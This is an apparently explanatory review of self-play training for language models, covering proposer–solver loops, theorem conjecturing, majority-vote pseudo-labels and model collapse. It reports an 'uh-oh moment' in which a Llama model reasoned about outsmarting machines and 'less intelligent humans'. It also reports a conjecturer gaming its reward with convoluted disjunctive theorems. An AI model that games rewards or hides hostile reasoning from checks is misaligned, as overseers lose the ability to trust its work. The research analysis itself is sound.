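Training the proposer mattered less. When only the solver's responses counted in the updates, the score fell by 1.4 points to 45.4. In other experiments, an untrained proposer held the solver back much more. *Search Self-play* (2025) applies a similar loop to agents that use search tools. When its proposer stayed fixed, the solver's reward quickly reached about 0.9, leaving little to learn. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) also found that the solver soon mastered a frozen proposer's questions. The loss in the Absolute Zero experiment may have been small because the proposer used the solver's current weights, so it still changed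 as the solver learned.

Some attempts to make the tasks harder failed. When Zhao and colleagues removed the comments from the proposer's programs, performance dropped significantly. They suggest that the comments had served as hints that made some otherwise impossible tasks solvable. In another variant, the proposer had to build new programs out of old ones, but it often wrote a program that just returned the old program's result.

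### What "zero data" leaves out

"Zero data" means that the loop uses no human-written tasks or answers, but the models had already learned from vast amounts of human text and code. Without that knowledge, the first proposer could not have written a working Python function. The gains also depended on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B, which was much weaker at programming, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from reinforcement learning on human-written math problems.

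People also wrote the prompts, which suggest what to include in a difficult program, such as trees, graphs and dynamic programming. They chose Python too, and its interpreter is the main source of new information during training. The interpreter reliably returns a program's output, which the model that wrote the program may be unable to predict.

The interpreter does not supply new subjects or new kinds of problem. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model in such a loop cannot set challenges beyond its own knowledge and tends to amplify its errors. They cite *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), which reran the Absolute Zero code on two Coder models, partly to examine whether self-play produces reasoning beyond the base model's capacity. A verifier reduces the amplification of errors, since a wrong prediction earns no reward however confident the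 model is, but it does less to help the model set challenges beyond its knowledge.

### The "uh-oh moment"

At step 132 of training, before writing a task, the Llama model generated reasoning that described a "ludicrous and convoluted" function meant to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and report several worrying examples from this model.

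The instructions explain much of the wording. The model was prompted to write a program whose output would be hard to predict, and the prompt described the task as an I.Q. test for a "test subject". This is close to telling the model to outsmart the reader, although the prompt did not mention less intelligent humans. The reward was also higher for programs that the solver usually got wrong.

The example is weak evidence that the model had acquired a hostile goal. The model produced it when asked for a difficult puzzle, and Zhao and colleagues do not report that it acted on the idea in any other way. They also don't say how often such reasoning occurred, or whether the untrained Llama model produces it from the same prompt, so the example cannot show that self-play caused the reasoning.

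It does show a gap in the supervision, because the interpreter checks the program but not the reasoning that led to it. Training can therefore reinforce disturbing reasoning when it leads to a useful task. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the loop may still need human oversight even though it needs no human-written tasks.

### SGS: practice theorems for unsolved problems

The Absolute Zero Reasoner trained for 500 steps. Bailey and colleagues studied what happens when such a loop runs for much longer, with the fixed goal of proving as many as possible of 3,323 theorems. The theorems are written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Most come from a large collection of math problems, from grade school to university level, that software had translated into Lean. The researchers filtered out easy theorems and tried to remove false ones.

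The solver, conjecturer and guide in SGS all start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs. In each round, the solver attempts every target theorem eight times. For each theorem the solver has not yet proved, the conjecturer (the proposer in this system) writes a simpler, related theorem as practice, which the solver also attempts eight times. The guide scores the practice theorem. The solver and conjecturer then train separately, while the guide stays fixed.

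The conjecturer's reward is a product:

$$R=R_{\text{solve}}\times R_{\text{guide}}.$$

*R*<sub>solve</sub> resembles the learnability reward. It is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of its batch. Otherwise, it is 1 minus the fraction of proof attempts that succeed. The guide rates the theorem's relevance to the target from 0 to 5, then adds up to two points for a simple conclusion and one point if there are no unnecessary assumptions. If the conclusion is very complicated, the guide's score is zero.

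Suppose the solver proves a practice theorem in two of eight attempts, so *R*<sub>solve</sub> is 0.75. If the guide gives the theorem four points for relevance, one for simplicity and one for having no unnecessary assumptions, *R*<sub>guide</sub> is 6 and the reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. A theorem that is suitably hard but irrelevant and convoluted gets little or no reward.

### How an unguided conjecturer games its reward

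Without the guide, the conjecturer only had to find theorems that the solver could sometimes prove. After about four million generated responses, the conjecturer began to produce many more of these, but the solver made slower progress on the targets. More than 80% of the practice theorems now had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with less than 10% of the targets. The practice theorems' conclusions had also grown to nearly ten times the usual length.

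Such statements are an easy way to earn the reward. "A or B or C" is true if any one of its parts is true, so a long list can contain something provable that is hard for the solver to find. Lean checks whether the proof is valid, not whether the theorem was worth proving, so it did not prevent the solver from practicing on useless problems.

With the guide, the practice theorems stayed about as long and as simple as the targets. For one target about a triangle, the guided conjecturer wrote a version that assumed an order for the side lengths, which is a natural first case in a proof. The unguided conjecturer wrote a convoluted set of alternatives for the same target.

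Bailey and colleagues compared several versions of the method:

| Version | Result on the target theorems |
|---|---|
| Full SGS | Best |
| Without the guide | Slightly worse |
| With a frozen conjecturer and no guide reward | Worse again, but better than ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Without targets in the conjecturer's prompt, and no guide | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning |

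The guide's effect on the final score was modest. Curves fitted to the results suggest that SGS would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets with the guide and 65.5% without it, and random variation in the fits is about 1.1 points. Showing the conjecturer an unsolved target mattered more. When the conjecturer could write about any subject, many of its theorems were difficult for the solver, but practicing on them did not help the solver prove more targets.

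This result is consistent with the gains in Absolute Zero, which started from general models with little training in reasoning. DeepSeek had already trained its prover with large-scale reinforcement learning in Lean, so more training on arbitrary problems probably helped it less.

A frozen conjecturer cannot learn to game its reward, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the conjecturer wrote and had less useful practice left. Bailey and colleagues note that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, used a fixed Gemini model as its conjecturer while training on hard problems.

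### When the solver stops varying

The conjecturer's reward also depends on the solver, because a theorem counts as suitably difficult only if some attempts succeed and others fail. Suppose the solver makes eight independent attempts at a theorem, each with a 30% chance of success. All eight will fail about 6% of the time and will almost never all succeed, so the conjecturer nearly always gets a useful signal. But if the solver writes the same proof every time, the attempts must all succeed or all fail, and the conjecturer gets no reward.

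The usual measure of this variety is entropy, or how spread out the model's probabilities are. Bailey and colleagues first trained the solver with CISPO, which, like GRPO, scores each attempt against the average for the same problem. The solver's entropy fell rapidly, and its success rates on individual problems clustered at 0% and 100%. The conjecturer stopped learning, and the complete system did no better than CISPO without self-play.

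They solved this with a simpler update that trains only on correct proofs of problems the solver proves in at most half of its attempts. Problems it has nearly mastered therefore no longer push it toward repeating one proof. With this update, entropy remained stable in SGS, and the conjecturer learned to write theorems with a range of success rates. The steady supply of new theorems seems to have helped keep the solver's proofs varied. Bailey and colleagues expect that CISPO could also work with an entropy bonus or a KL penalty for moving away from the base model.

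### What 200 rounds achieved

SGS took fewer than 80 rounds to pass the level at which a fitted curve predicts the best ordinary reinforcement learning method would plateau. After 200 rounds and 6.3 million generated responses, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did in four attempts at each.

That comparison is weak evidence about which model is generally the better prover, because by then the smaller model had attempted every target about 1,600 times and trained on its successes. A target also counted as solved if the model had proved it even once during the run. The experiment does show that self-play can use extra computation to find proofs that a smaller model would otherwise not find. Ordinary reinforcement learning left 1,346 targets unproved after four million responses. SGS eventually proved almost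 10% of these, although it took about eight million responses.

SGS also used outside information from sources other than Lean. The conjecturer aimed its practice theorems at targets that came from problems written by people. The researchers also read practice theorems from a long test run, looked for flaws, and changed the guide's instructions so that it would give theorems with those flaws lower scores. The model applied the standard for a good theorem by itself, but much of that standard came from this work. Because the original model often gave the guide's scores in the wrong format, the researchers also trained it on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini.

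Bailey and colleagues expect the most useful kinds of practice to change as the solver improves, so a fixed guide may not be enough for longer runs. They suggest training the guide to recognize theorems that soon led to a proof of their target.

### From single tasks to whole environments

An agent that books travel or manages files has to take many steps, and each one changes the situation. It needs a simulated environment to practice in, which is expensive to build. Liu, Yu and colleagues report that major AI laboratories have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on training environments. In SPADE, the model writes the environment as a Python program, with its own rules and reward function, and then practices in it.

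The model also writes a hint for each environment. As designer, it earns the difference between the agent's reward with the hint and without it. If the agent earns 0.8 with the hint and 0.3 without, the designer earns 0.5. The designer earns nothing for an impossible environment, where the hint doesn't help, or for a trivial one, where the agent doesn't need it.

This makes verification weaker than in Absolute Zero. Python can confirm that the environment runs, but the model writes the test of success, and that test could be poor. SPADE brings in outside information by basing each environment on a document from a large pretraining collection, which the researchers found critical to its success. With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE scored an average of 5.3 points higher than the best fixed-environment method across eight tests of math, science, programming and reasoning.

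*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), from ETH Zurich and the chip company Qualcomm, keeps the environment fixed and has the proposer explore it. The proposer carries out a task, describes it in words, and saves the final state. A solver starting from the same point then has to reach that state. Every accepted task is possible because the proposer has already done it, and comparing the two states requires no judge.

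The proposer also saves intermediate states, and the solver gets partial credit for each one it reaches. Suppose a task has four saved states, and four failed attempts reach 0, 1, 1 and 2 of them. Their rewards are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, so GRPO can still favor the best attempt. If only success counted, all four would earn zero and provide no training signal.

On AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated apps, a 30-billion-parameter agent trained this way completed 59.7% of tasks. The best earlier self-play method reached 51.9%, and reinforcement learning on human-written tasks reached 62.7%. Training on human-written tasks after self-play improved the results further, so neither kind of task could fully replace the other.

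### Starting from random weights

All these loops start with a model already trained on large amounts of human text. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) instead trained two small networks from random weights. One network, the generator, writes programs, which a computer runs to produce sequences of bytes. The other, the learner, practices predicting each byte from those before it.

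The programs run on a universal Turing machine, a simple kind of computer that can in principle carry out any computation. Its language has eight basic instructions and a few added shortcuts. Every string of instructions is a valid program, so the generator can begin by writing at random. One short program outputs the odd numbers, and others output the Fibonacci numbers or the powers of 3.

Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for sequences that the learner found hard to predict. But random bytes are as hard to predict as anything can be, and the learner gains nothing from them. The final reward instead measures whether a sequence continues what the learner has recently been learning:

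$$r=\left|\left\langle \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(y;\theta_e),\;P_e\odot(\theta_{\lfloor e/2\rfloor}-\theta_e)\right\rangle\right|.$$

The gradient on the left describes how the weights would change if the learner trained on sequence *y*. The difference on the right is how the weights have moved since the halfway point of training so far, and *P*<sub>*e*</sub> rescales each weight as the training algorithm does. A sequence the learner has mastered gives a gradient near zero. Random bytes may give a large gradient, but it usually points in a direction unrelated to the learner's progress, so the reward is still small.

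The generator found structure much faster than chance. A program for the Fibonacci numbers appeared by round 512, while random sampling would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds. The learner also got better at predicting real text, images, speech, music and DNA without training on any of them. On text, the part of its error that more computation could remove fell by about 8% with each doubling of computation. Learners trained on randomly sampled programs improved much more slowly, so access to every possible program was not enough without a way to choose among them.

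This comes closer to training without human data than Absolute Zero does, but human choices still shaped it. The researchers used real text and DNA to select training settings, and they chose the reward after trying several others in small experiments. The networks also had fewer than 25 million parameters, so the results may not carry over to models of ordinary size.

Computation alone can produce patterns that occur in many kinds of data, such as repetition, nesting and counting, but not the spelling of a French verb or the name of a river. Cowsik and colleagues tested the method as preparation for ordinary training and do not present it as a replacement for natural data. A model starting from the self-play weights needed 320 million tokens of audio to converge, compared with 496 million from random weights. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. These figures exclude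 the computation used for self-play, and most of the difference in accuracy had disappeared by the end of training.

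## R-Zero: self-set tasks marked by majority vote

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on math problems written in ordinary English, without any human-written problems or answers. A Python interpreter can check what a program returns, but it can't directly mark the answers to these problems. One copy of the base model, the challenger, writes the problems. Another copy, the solver, answers each problem several times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.

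### One round of R-Zero

The two copies have separate weights and train in turn. First, the solver's weights stay fixed while the challenger trains. Its prompt requests a new competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The solver answers each problem ten times, and *p* is the share of those answers that match the most common one. The challenger's reward is

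$$r=1-2\left|p-\tfrac12\right|.$$

| Answers that agree, out of ten | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger's reward | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

R-Zero lowers this reward with a repetition penalty. It groups the problems in a batch by BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share, and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward of every problem in that group. If a quarter of the batch consists of near copies of one another, the reward for each of them falls by 0.25.

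After five training steps, the challenger writes 8,000 problems, and the solver answers each one ten times. The data gate keeps only problems on which three to seven answers agree. The solver then trains on these for 15 steps with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. The next round starts with the updated solver.

### Agreement without accuracy

Huang and colleagues justify the reward with a lower bound on how much the solver can still learn from a problem. The bound is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the solver's chance of answering correctly, so it is largest when *p* is 50%. In R-Zero, however, *p* measures only how often the solver's answers match the majority answer, which may be wrong.

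Suppose the right answer is 15, and the solver answers 12 six times and 15 four times. The challenger receives a reward of 0.8, and the problem passes the gate with 12 as its pseudo-label. Training then makes the solver more likely to answer 12 and less likely to answer 15.

A problem with no right answer can earn an even higher reward. If it gives a rectangle's perimeter as 20 cm and asks for the area, the solver might assume a square half the time and other shapes the rest, which earns the full reward of 1. Huang and colleagues expected the gate to remove many ambiguous problems, because answers to them often disagree too much. But *Questioning the Questions* (2026) found that the gate made matters worse. In that study, GPT-5.6-Sol assessed 200 problems from each of five rounds of R-Zero. The share of invalid problems grew over time, and in the fifth round only 27.64% of the problems that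 passed the gate were valid.

They also built two training sets of 1,273 problems each. The sets shared 766 valid problems, and the other 507 were invalid in one set and repaired in the other. Comparing the two, they concluded that invalid problems contribute to the solver's decline.

Consensus can also be wrong on well-posed questions. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) trains models to answer questions about videos and computes the true answers by running programs. When a 4-billion-parameter model answered each question eight times, its most common answer was wrong for 56.8% of the questions. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the figure was 48.2%. The smaller model chose the same wrong option all eight times for 21.3% of its questions. R-Zero's gate would discard these unanimous errors, but a stricter requirement for agreement would keep them.

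### Early gains and a later decline

Three rounds of R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven math tests by 6.49 points. Most of the gain came in the first round, and a fourth round reversed part of it.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math average, 0.6 billion parameters | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| Math average, 1.7 billion | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
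| Math average, 4 billion | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |
| Pseudo-label accuracy at 4 billion, judged by GPT-4o | – | 79.0% | 69.0% | 63.0% | – |
| Pseudo-label accuracy at 4 billion, judged by Gemini | – | 71.0% | 56.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% |

The paper's abstract also reports a gain of 7.54 points in general reasoning, but *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) lists the same gain for an average of four scores, one of which is the math average. In the conference version of the R-Zero paper, the average of the three general tests rises by 4.81 points, from 26.34 to 31.15. Much of the difference between the two gains comes from the untrained model's score on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), which is 37.38 in one table and 50.58 in the other.

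Training on problems from an untrained challenger produced about a third of R-Zero's math gain for the 4-billion-parameter model and about two-thirds for the 8-billion-parameter model. R-Zero also worked as preparation for training on human-labeled problems. Those problems alone raised the smaller model's math average to 48.99, about as high as three rounds of R-Zero did. Training on them after two rounds of R-Zero raised it to 51.34, but after three rounds only to 49.62.

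The solver kept improving even as its pseudo-labels became less accurate. A pseudo-label can still help if it is more likely to be right than a single answer from the solver, which is the generation–verification gap with the majority vote as verifier. By GPT-4o's judgment, 79% of the first round's labels were right, while the model that produced them answered 48% of the same problems correctly. In the third round, the figures were 63% and 45%. The gap had narrowed from 31 points to 18, but the labels were still more accurate than the solver's typical answer.

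Label errors alone don't explain when the decline begins. The smallest model got worse after a round in which Gemini judged 70.6% of its labels correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model improved until its label accuracy fell to 48.8%. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-made data also reduces variety and amplifies the model's biases.

Huang and colleagues also tried one set of weights for both roles, as in Absolute Zero. With shared weights, the math average peaked at 47.31 after the first round and fell to 43.89 by the fourth, and the pseudo-labels were less accurate throughout. They suggest that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself. But the two roles can make the same mistakes even with separate weights. *False Frontiers* (2026) studied agents that write and answer questions using search tools, and used an auditor to compare their answers with the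 source documents. As training continued, the internal reward and false agreement between proposer and solver rose together.

### DARC's moving target

In *DARC*, Fan, Ye and Lin (2026) argue that the loop would be unstable even with perfect labels, because the challenger's target depends on a solver that keeps changing. In their simplified model, each problem has a difficulty τ, the solver has an ability φ, and the chance of a right answer is σ(φ − τ). The challenger's objective is highest when this chance is 50%.

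Suppose the solver's ability is 0 and the typical problem has difficulty 0.3, so the solver succeeds 43% of the time. The challenger's gradient favors easier problems, and a step to difficulty 0.2 raises the success rate to 45%. Training then raises the solver's ability to 1, so it would solve 67% of the old problems and 69% of the new ones. The challenger's step moved it closer to its target for the old solver but further from its target for the new one. Fan and colleagues prove that a small enough step always has this effect if the typical difficulty lies between the solver's old and new abilities.

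The theorem concerns a single step and does not show that the errors build up. In R-Zero, the challenger gets five training steps against each new solver before it writes the next training set, so it has a chance to adjust its questions to that solver.

To look for the problem in practice, Fan and colleagues reran R-Zero and tested solvers from different rounds on each round's problems, using DeepSeek-3.2's answers as the standard. In a stable loop, later problems should be harder for every solver, and later solvers should do better on every set of problems. Instead, the problems got harder in the third round, easier for all the solvers in the fourth, and harder again in the fifth.

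They also point out that solvers averaged only about 44% accuracy on problems from the matching round, below the 50% target. This is weaker evidence of instability, because the target applies to agreement, and the share of correct answers can't exceed the share of the most common answer. Even if the challenger hit 50% agreement every time, accuracy would be lower whenever some of the majority answers were wrong.

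### The same problem in new words

Li and colleagues trace the decline to a lack of variety that R-Zero's repetition penalty doesn't detect. For example, one problem might describe ten chickens and rabbits with 28 legs, and another ten motorcycles and cars with 28 wheels. BLEU treats them as different because they share few words, but both require solving *x* + *y* = 10 and 2*x* + 4*y* = 28. The penalty also compares problems only within a batch, so the challenger can return to kinds of problem that earned high rewards in earlier rounds.

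GPT-4o compared new problems with the most similar ones from earlier rounds, and the share it judged equivalent rose from 71% to 84% as R-Zero continued. R-Zero's own repetition penalty fell over the same period. By the fifth round, the 4-billion-parameter model's math average had fallen to 42.9, almost back to its starting point. The 8-billion-parameter model's average fell much less, from 54.7 to 53.1.

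R-Diverse changes how the loop measures repetition. A separate coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, translates each problem into a short Python function with generic variable names, and another model turns the function into a vector. The chicken and motorcycle problems then look nearly identical. A memory bank stores the vectors from all earlier rounds, and the challenger loses reward if a new problem is too close to any one of them or to the collection as a whole. Problems from earlier rounds make up 30% of the solver's training data, which helps it keep earlier skills.

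With these changes, Qwen3-4B-Base improved in all five rounds and reached a math average of 52.59. The average was only 49.62 without the memory-based penalty and the old problems, and 50.50 when R-Diverse went back to comparing words. R-Diverse still uses majority votes as labels and never runs the Python functions to check an answer, so the result suggests that repetitive problems caused much of R-Zero's decline.

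It also suggests that training against a changing solver need not cause large swings in difficulty. R-Diverse trains its challenger against the latest solver, as R-Zero does. In a similar comparison across rounds, with GPT-4o supplying the answers, the targeted solver's pass rate on each new set of problems was between 47% and 50.5%. The problems also became harder overall. The base model solved 47.5% of the first-round problems and 39.0% of the fifth-round problems.

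### Adding documents or human examples

DARC, by Fan and colleagues, uses documents to address both the moving target and the wrong labels. Its proposer receives a document and a target success rate of 80%, 50% or 20%, and writes a question based on the document. A solver with fixed weights attempts the question eight times. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the absolute difference between the actual and target success rates, or −1 if another model judges that the question doesn't fit the document. With a target of 50% and three correct answers out of eight, the reward is 0.875.

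The proposer then stops training and writes a full set of questions, which the solver works through from easy to hard. A copy of the solver that also sees the source document produces the pseudo-labels. DARC calls this asymmetric self-distillation, although the copy passes on only a final answer, not a probability for every token.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces R-Few, which instead adds a small set of human-labeled examples. These make up 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The challenger's prompt includes up to five randomly chosen examples, and the solver trains on a mixture of human-labeled and self-made problems of medium difficulty.

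The examples also kept the challenger from gaming its reward. In R-Zero, the variety of word pairs in the problems fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps, then recovered only because the problems became much longer. Yu and colleagues argue that later problems were harder mainly because they were longer, not because they required deeper reasoning. With R-Few, length and variety stayed stable while difficulty still rose.

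| Training | What it adds to the base model's knowledge | Qwen3-4B-Base, nine tests | Qwen3-8B-Base, nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | Python interpreter | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | Majority votes only | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 labeled examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 labeled examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| DARC | Unlabeled documents | 52.2 | 56.3 |
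| General-Reasoner | All 232,000 labeled examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Zero slightly outscored Absolute Zero in this comparison, even though Absolute Zero gets its answers by running Python, which is far more reliable than R-Zero's majority vote. Five of the nine tests are in mathematics, which R-Zero trains on, while Absolute Zero trains on programs. Over a few rounds, training on relevant tasks with some wrong labels can apparently help as much as training on less relevant tasks with correct ones.

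DARC's gains came partly from the documents themselves. Ordinary next-token training on the same documents raised the smaller model's math average from 53.1 to 62.9, and DARC raised it to 66.7. For the larger model, ordinary training accounted for only 2.2 points of DARC's 7.8-point gain. Showing the document to the copy that produced the labels added only 1.7 points for the smaller model, which reached 65.0 without it. When the untrained model's answers with and without the document differed, it did better with the document only 50.9% of the time on average, and it did worse with the document when documents were long.

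### How far a loop can go without a verifier

Even with existing questions, repeated training on pseudo-labels seems to bring most of its benefit early. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, report that average math-test scores rose from 37.1 to 40.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 45.3 to 50.6 for the 7B version by the third iteration. Further iterations brought little gain or made the models worse, which they attribute to accumulated errors in the pseudo-labels. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) reports more success with a system that diagnoses the solver's weaknesses and keeps only questions whose leading answer is clearly ahead of the next. The solver's math average still peaked in the fifth of seven rounds.

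Yu, Mou and colleagues also measured how varied a proposer's questions are when it has no examples. They had several models write 1,000 questions each and calculated each set's Vendi score, an estimate of how many distinct kinds of question it contains. Without examples, the highest score was 12.0, from DeepSeek-V4. A set of 175 existing questions scored 20.0, and prompts that drew on the whole set produced questions scoring 29.1. This supports the case for a few human examples, although the experiment did not train a solver on the questions.

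Tasks such as creative writing are harder still, because there may be no common answer for a majority vote to pick. A judge model usually replaces the vote, but style can mislead it. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the right response only 36% of the time on 150 examples where length, formatting or tone could mislead a judge. With a rubric that spelled out the criteria, it chose correctly 75% of the time.

A model can instead practice on problems that a program can check, even if the target problem can't be checked. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) does this for one competitive-programming problem at a time. The method, TTSP, adds two small sets of trainable weights to Qwen3-8B, one for a proposer and one for a solver. The proposer reads the target problem and writes related practice problems, each with a reference program. The solver's program passes if its outputs match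 the reference program's on a set of hidden inputs.

For example, one target is to find, for each number in a list, the largest possible greatest common divisor of a group of *K* numbers that includes it. One practice problem is to find only the largest integer that divides at least *K* numbers in the list. The proposer drafts the reference program first, then rewrites the question to match what the program does, so that the question and its answer are consistent. Its reward has the same form as R-Zero's, but *p* is the share of attempts that pass the tests.

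TTSP never uses a verifier for the target problem during training. On problems that Qwen3-8B solved sometimes but less than 70% of the time, TTSP raised the share of correct programs by 35 percentage points. Most of the improvement came within ten training steps.

Yoshiyama and colleagues also compared TTSP with a majority vote, which groups programs by their outputs and picks the largest group. When the right solution was the most common one, voting did slightly better than TTSP. When the right solution ranked second, voting did much worse, and when it ranked third or lower, voting failed while TTSP still solved some problems. Checked practice can therefore overcome a wrong consensus that voting would reinforce. But TTSP brought almost no improvement on problems the original model solved at most 10% of the time. They think such problems probably require outside information or a much stronger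 search.

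## What makes a self-play loop collapse: a controlled experiment

A model that trains on its own output can get worse even when nothing rewards bad output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this model collapse. Each generation of models trains on text that the previous generation wrote, and errors build up. At first, the models lose rare content. Later, their output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less.

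Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose one word in 1,000 of the original text is "heron", and a model that has learned the word frequencies perfectly generates 1,000 words to train its successor. If it draws each word independently, "heron" has a 37% chance of never appearing, and then no later generation can recover it. Real models add errors because they can't represent the data exactly and training doesn't find the best possible fit.

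Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text. Training on the original text lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real text, from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on text generated by their predecessors, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. It rose only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that later studies also proposed keeping some human data as a remedy.

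### When the reward favors agreement

A self-play loop uses a reward to select among the model's outputs rather than simply copying them. Selection by a verifier adds information that plain retraining lacks, but with an intrinsic reward the model can collapse within a single run. The model also writes the questions, so bad questions can harm later training.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* shows that rewarding a model for agreeing with itself can make it collapse. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of about 17,400 competition problems, using the majority answer among 32 attempts as the pseudo-label. At first, test scores rose about as fast as they did when the model was trained on the correct answers. They peaked between steps 400 and 600, then fell as the reward suddenly jumped. By step 1,200, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text and the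 answer 1.

Answering 1 to every problem maximizes this reward, because every answer then matches the majority. The model did not write the problems, so bad questions from a proposer can't explain the collapse.

### Separating the gate from the reward

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the reward or the choice of tasks matters more when the model writes its own problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for up to 700 steps on Absolute Zero's deduction task, with the model both writing the Python programs and predicting their outputs.

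The data gate admits a task to the training pool only if its program runs without an error and returns the same output twice. With the gate off, every task the software can parse enters the pool.

The solver's reward is either grounded or intrinsic. A grounded reward is 1 if the answer matches Python's output and 0 otherwise. An intrinsic reward is the fraction of the solver's 16 answers to the task that match the given answer. If 12 of the answers are 7 and 4 are 9, each 7 earns 0.75 and each 9 earns 0.25, regardless of what the program returns.

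The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's accuracy over eight new attempts. A grounded proposer's reward measures that accuracy against Python's output, while an intrinsic proposer's reward measures it against the output the proposer predicted.

Python complicates the experiment because the model was trained on a lot of it and some programs have no fixed output. Pu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a twin task in an artificial language, which has 15 operators and two integer variables. Every valid expression in it returns exactly one integer. For example, MAX(x, NEG(y)) returns 5 when x is 2 and y is −5.

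| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, twin task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Intrinsic | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
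| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, training succeeded with the gate and failed without it under every reward. The models trained with the gate also got better at predicting inputs and writing code, while those trained without it got worse at both.

On the twin task, only the intrinsic solvers collapsed without the gate. The gains with the gate were small. The test had 150 questions, so each score has a standard error of about four percentage points. Chance could explain a rise from 53% to 60%, but not a fall to 18%.

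The most surprising result came from the run with two intrinsic rewards and the gate, whose accuracy in Python rose to 67% although neither reward used Python's answers. As in R-Zero's early rounds, the solver's most common answer was probably right more often than a single sample. Some of the gain may also have come from learning the expected answer format, since 14% seems low for a model of this size.

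### Empty consensus and ambiguous tasks

Without the gate, the intrinsic solvers collapsed much as the majority-vote model did. Pu and colleagues tracked the difference between the solver's reward for agreement and its true accuracy. In Python, the difference reached almost 1.0 within about 200 steps, so the solver's answers nearly always agreed and were nearly always wrong. Once all 16 answers agree, GRPO has no signal to lead the solver back to correct answers.

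Once the solver had settled on an empty consensus, bad tasks earned more reward than good ones, because agreement is easiest to reach on a task with no clear answer.

The grounded solvers failed for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output could change from one run to the next. For example, a Python program that prints a set of words may list them in a different order each time. The same answer can then be right in one run and wrong in another, so even a reward computed by Python carries little information. The twin language has no such programs, and the grounded solvers stayed close to the untrained model's accuracy there.

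An uninformative reward explains why the solver stopped learning, but not why its accuracy fell from 14% to less than 1%. Something in the ungated tasks must have made the solver worse.

### The grounded proposer paradox

In Python, without the gate, the intrinsic solver reached its empty consensus in fewer steps when the proposer's reward was grounded, even though a proposer with access to the truth might be expected to slow a collapse. Pu and colleagues call this the grounded proposer paradox. They suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner, better-structured programs, which make it easier for an intrinsic solver to learn to give consistent answers.

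The reward formula suggests another possible explanation. A grounded proposer earns the most when the solver's answer differs from Python's, so it learns to write tasks that the solver gets wrong. An intrinsic solver that gives the same wrong answer every time is then rewarded for it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The paradox concerns only the speed of the collapse, since both Python runs ended near zero. It also disappears with the gate on, where training with the same pair of rewards reached 67%. On the twin task, the solver's final accuracy was 38% with the grounded proposer and 18% with the intrinsic one, so the grounded proposer did less harm by that measure.

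### Letting some bad tasks through

A gate can also be leaky. Pu and colleagues ran the Python loop with two intrinsic rewards and admitted a fraction ε of the tasks that failed the check:

$$\Pr(\text{task admitted})=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if it passes the check,}\\ \varepsilon & \text{if it fails.}\end{cases}$$

The experiment used seven leak rates (ε) from 0 to 1. At 5%, the difference between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on held-out tasks barely changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%. Held-out accuracy was still 65.1% at a leak rate of 20%, but only 0.4% at 40%.

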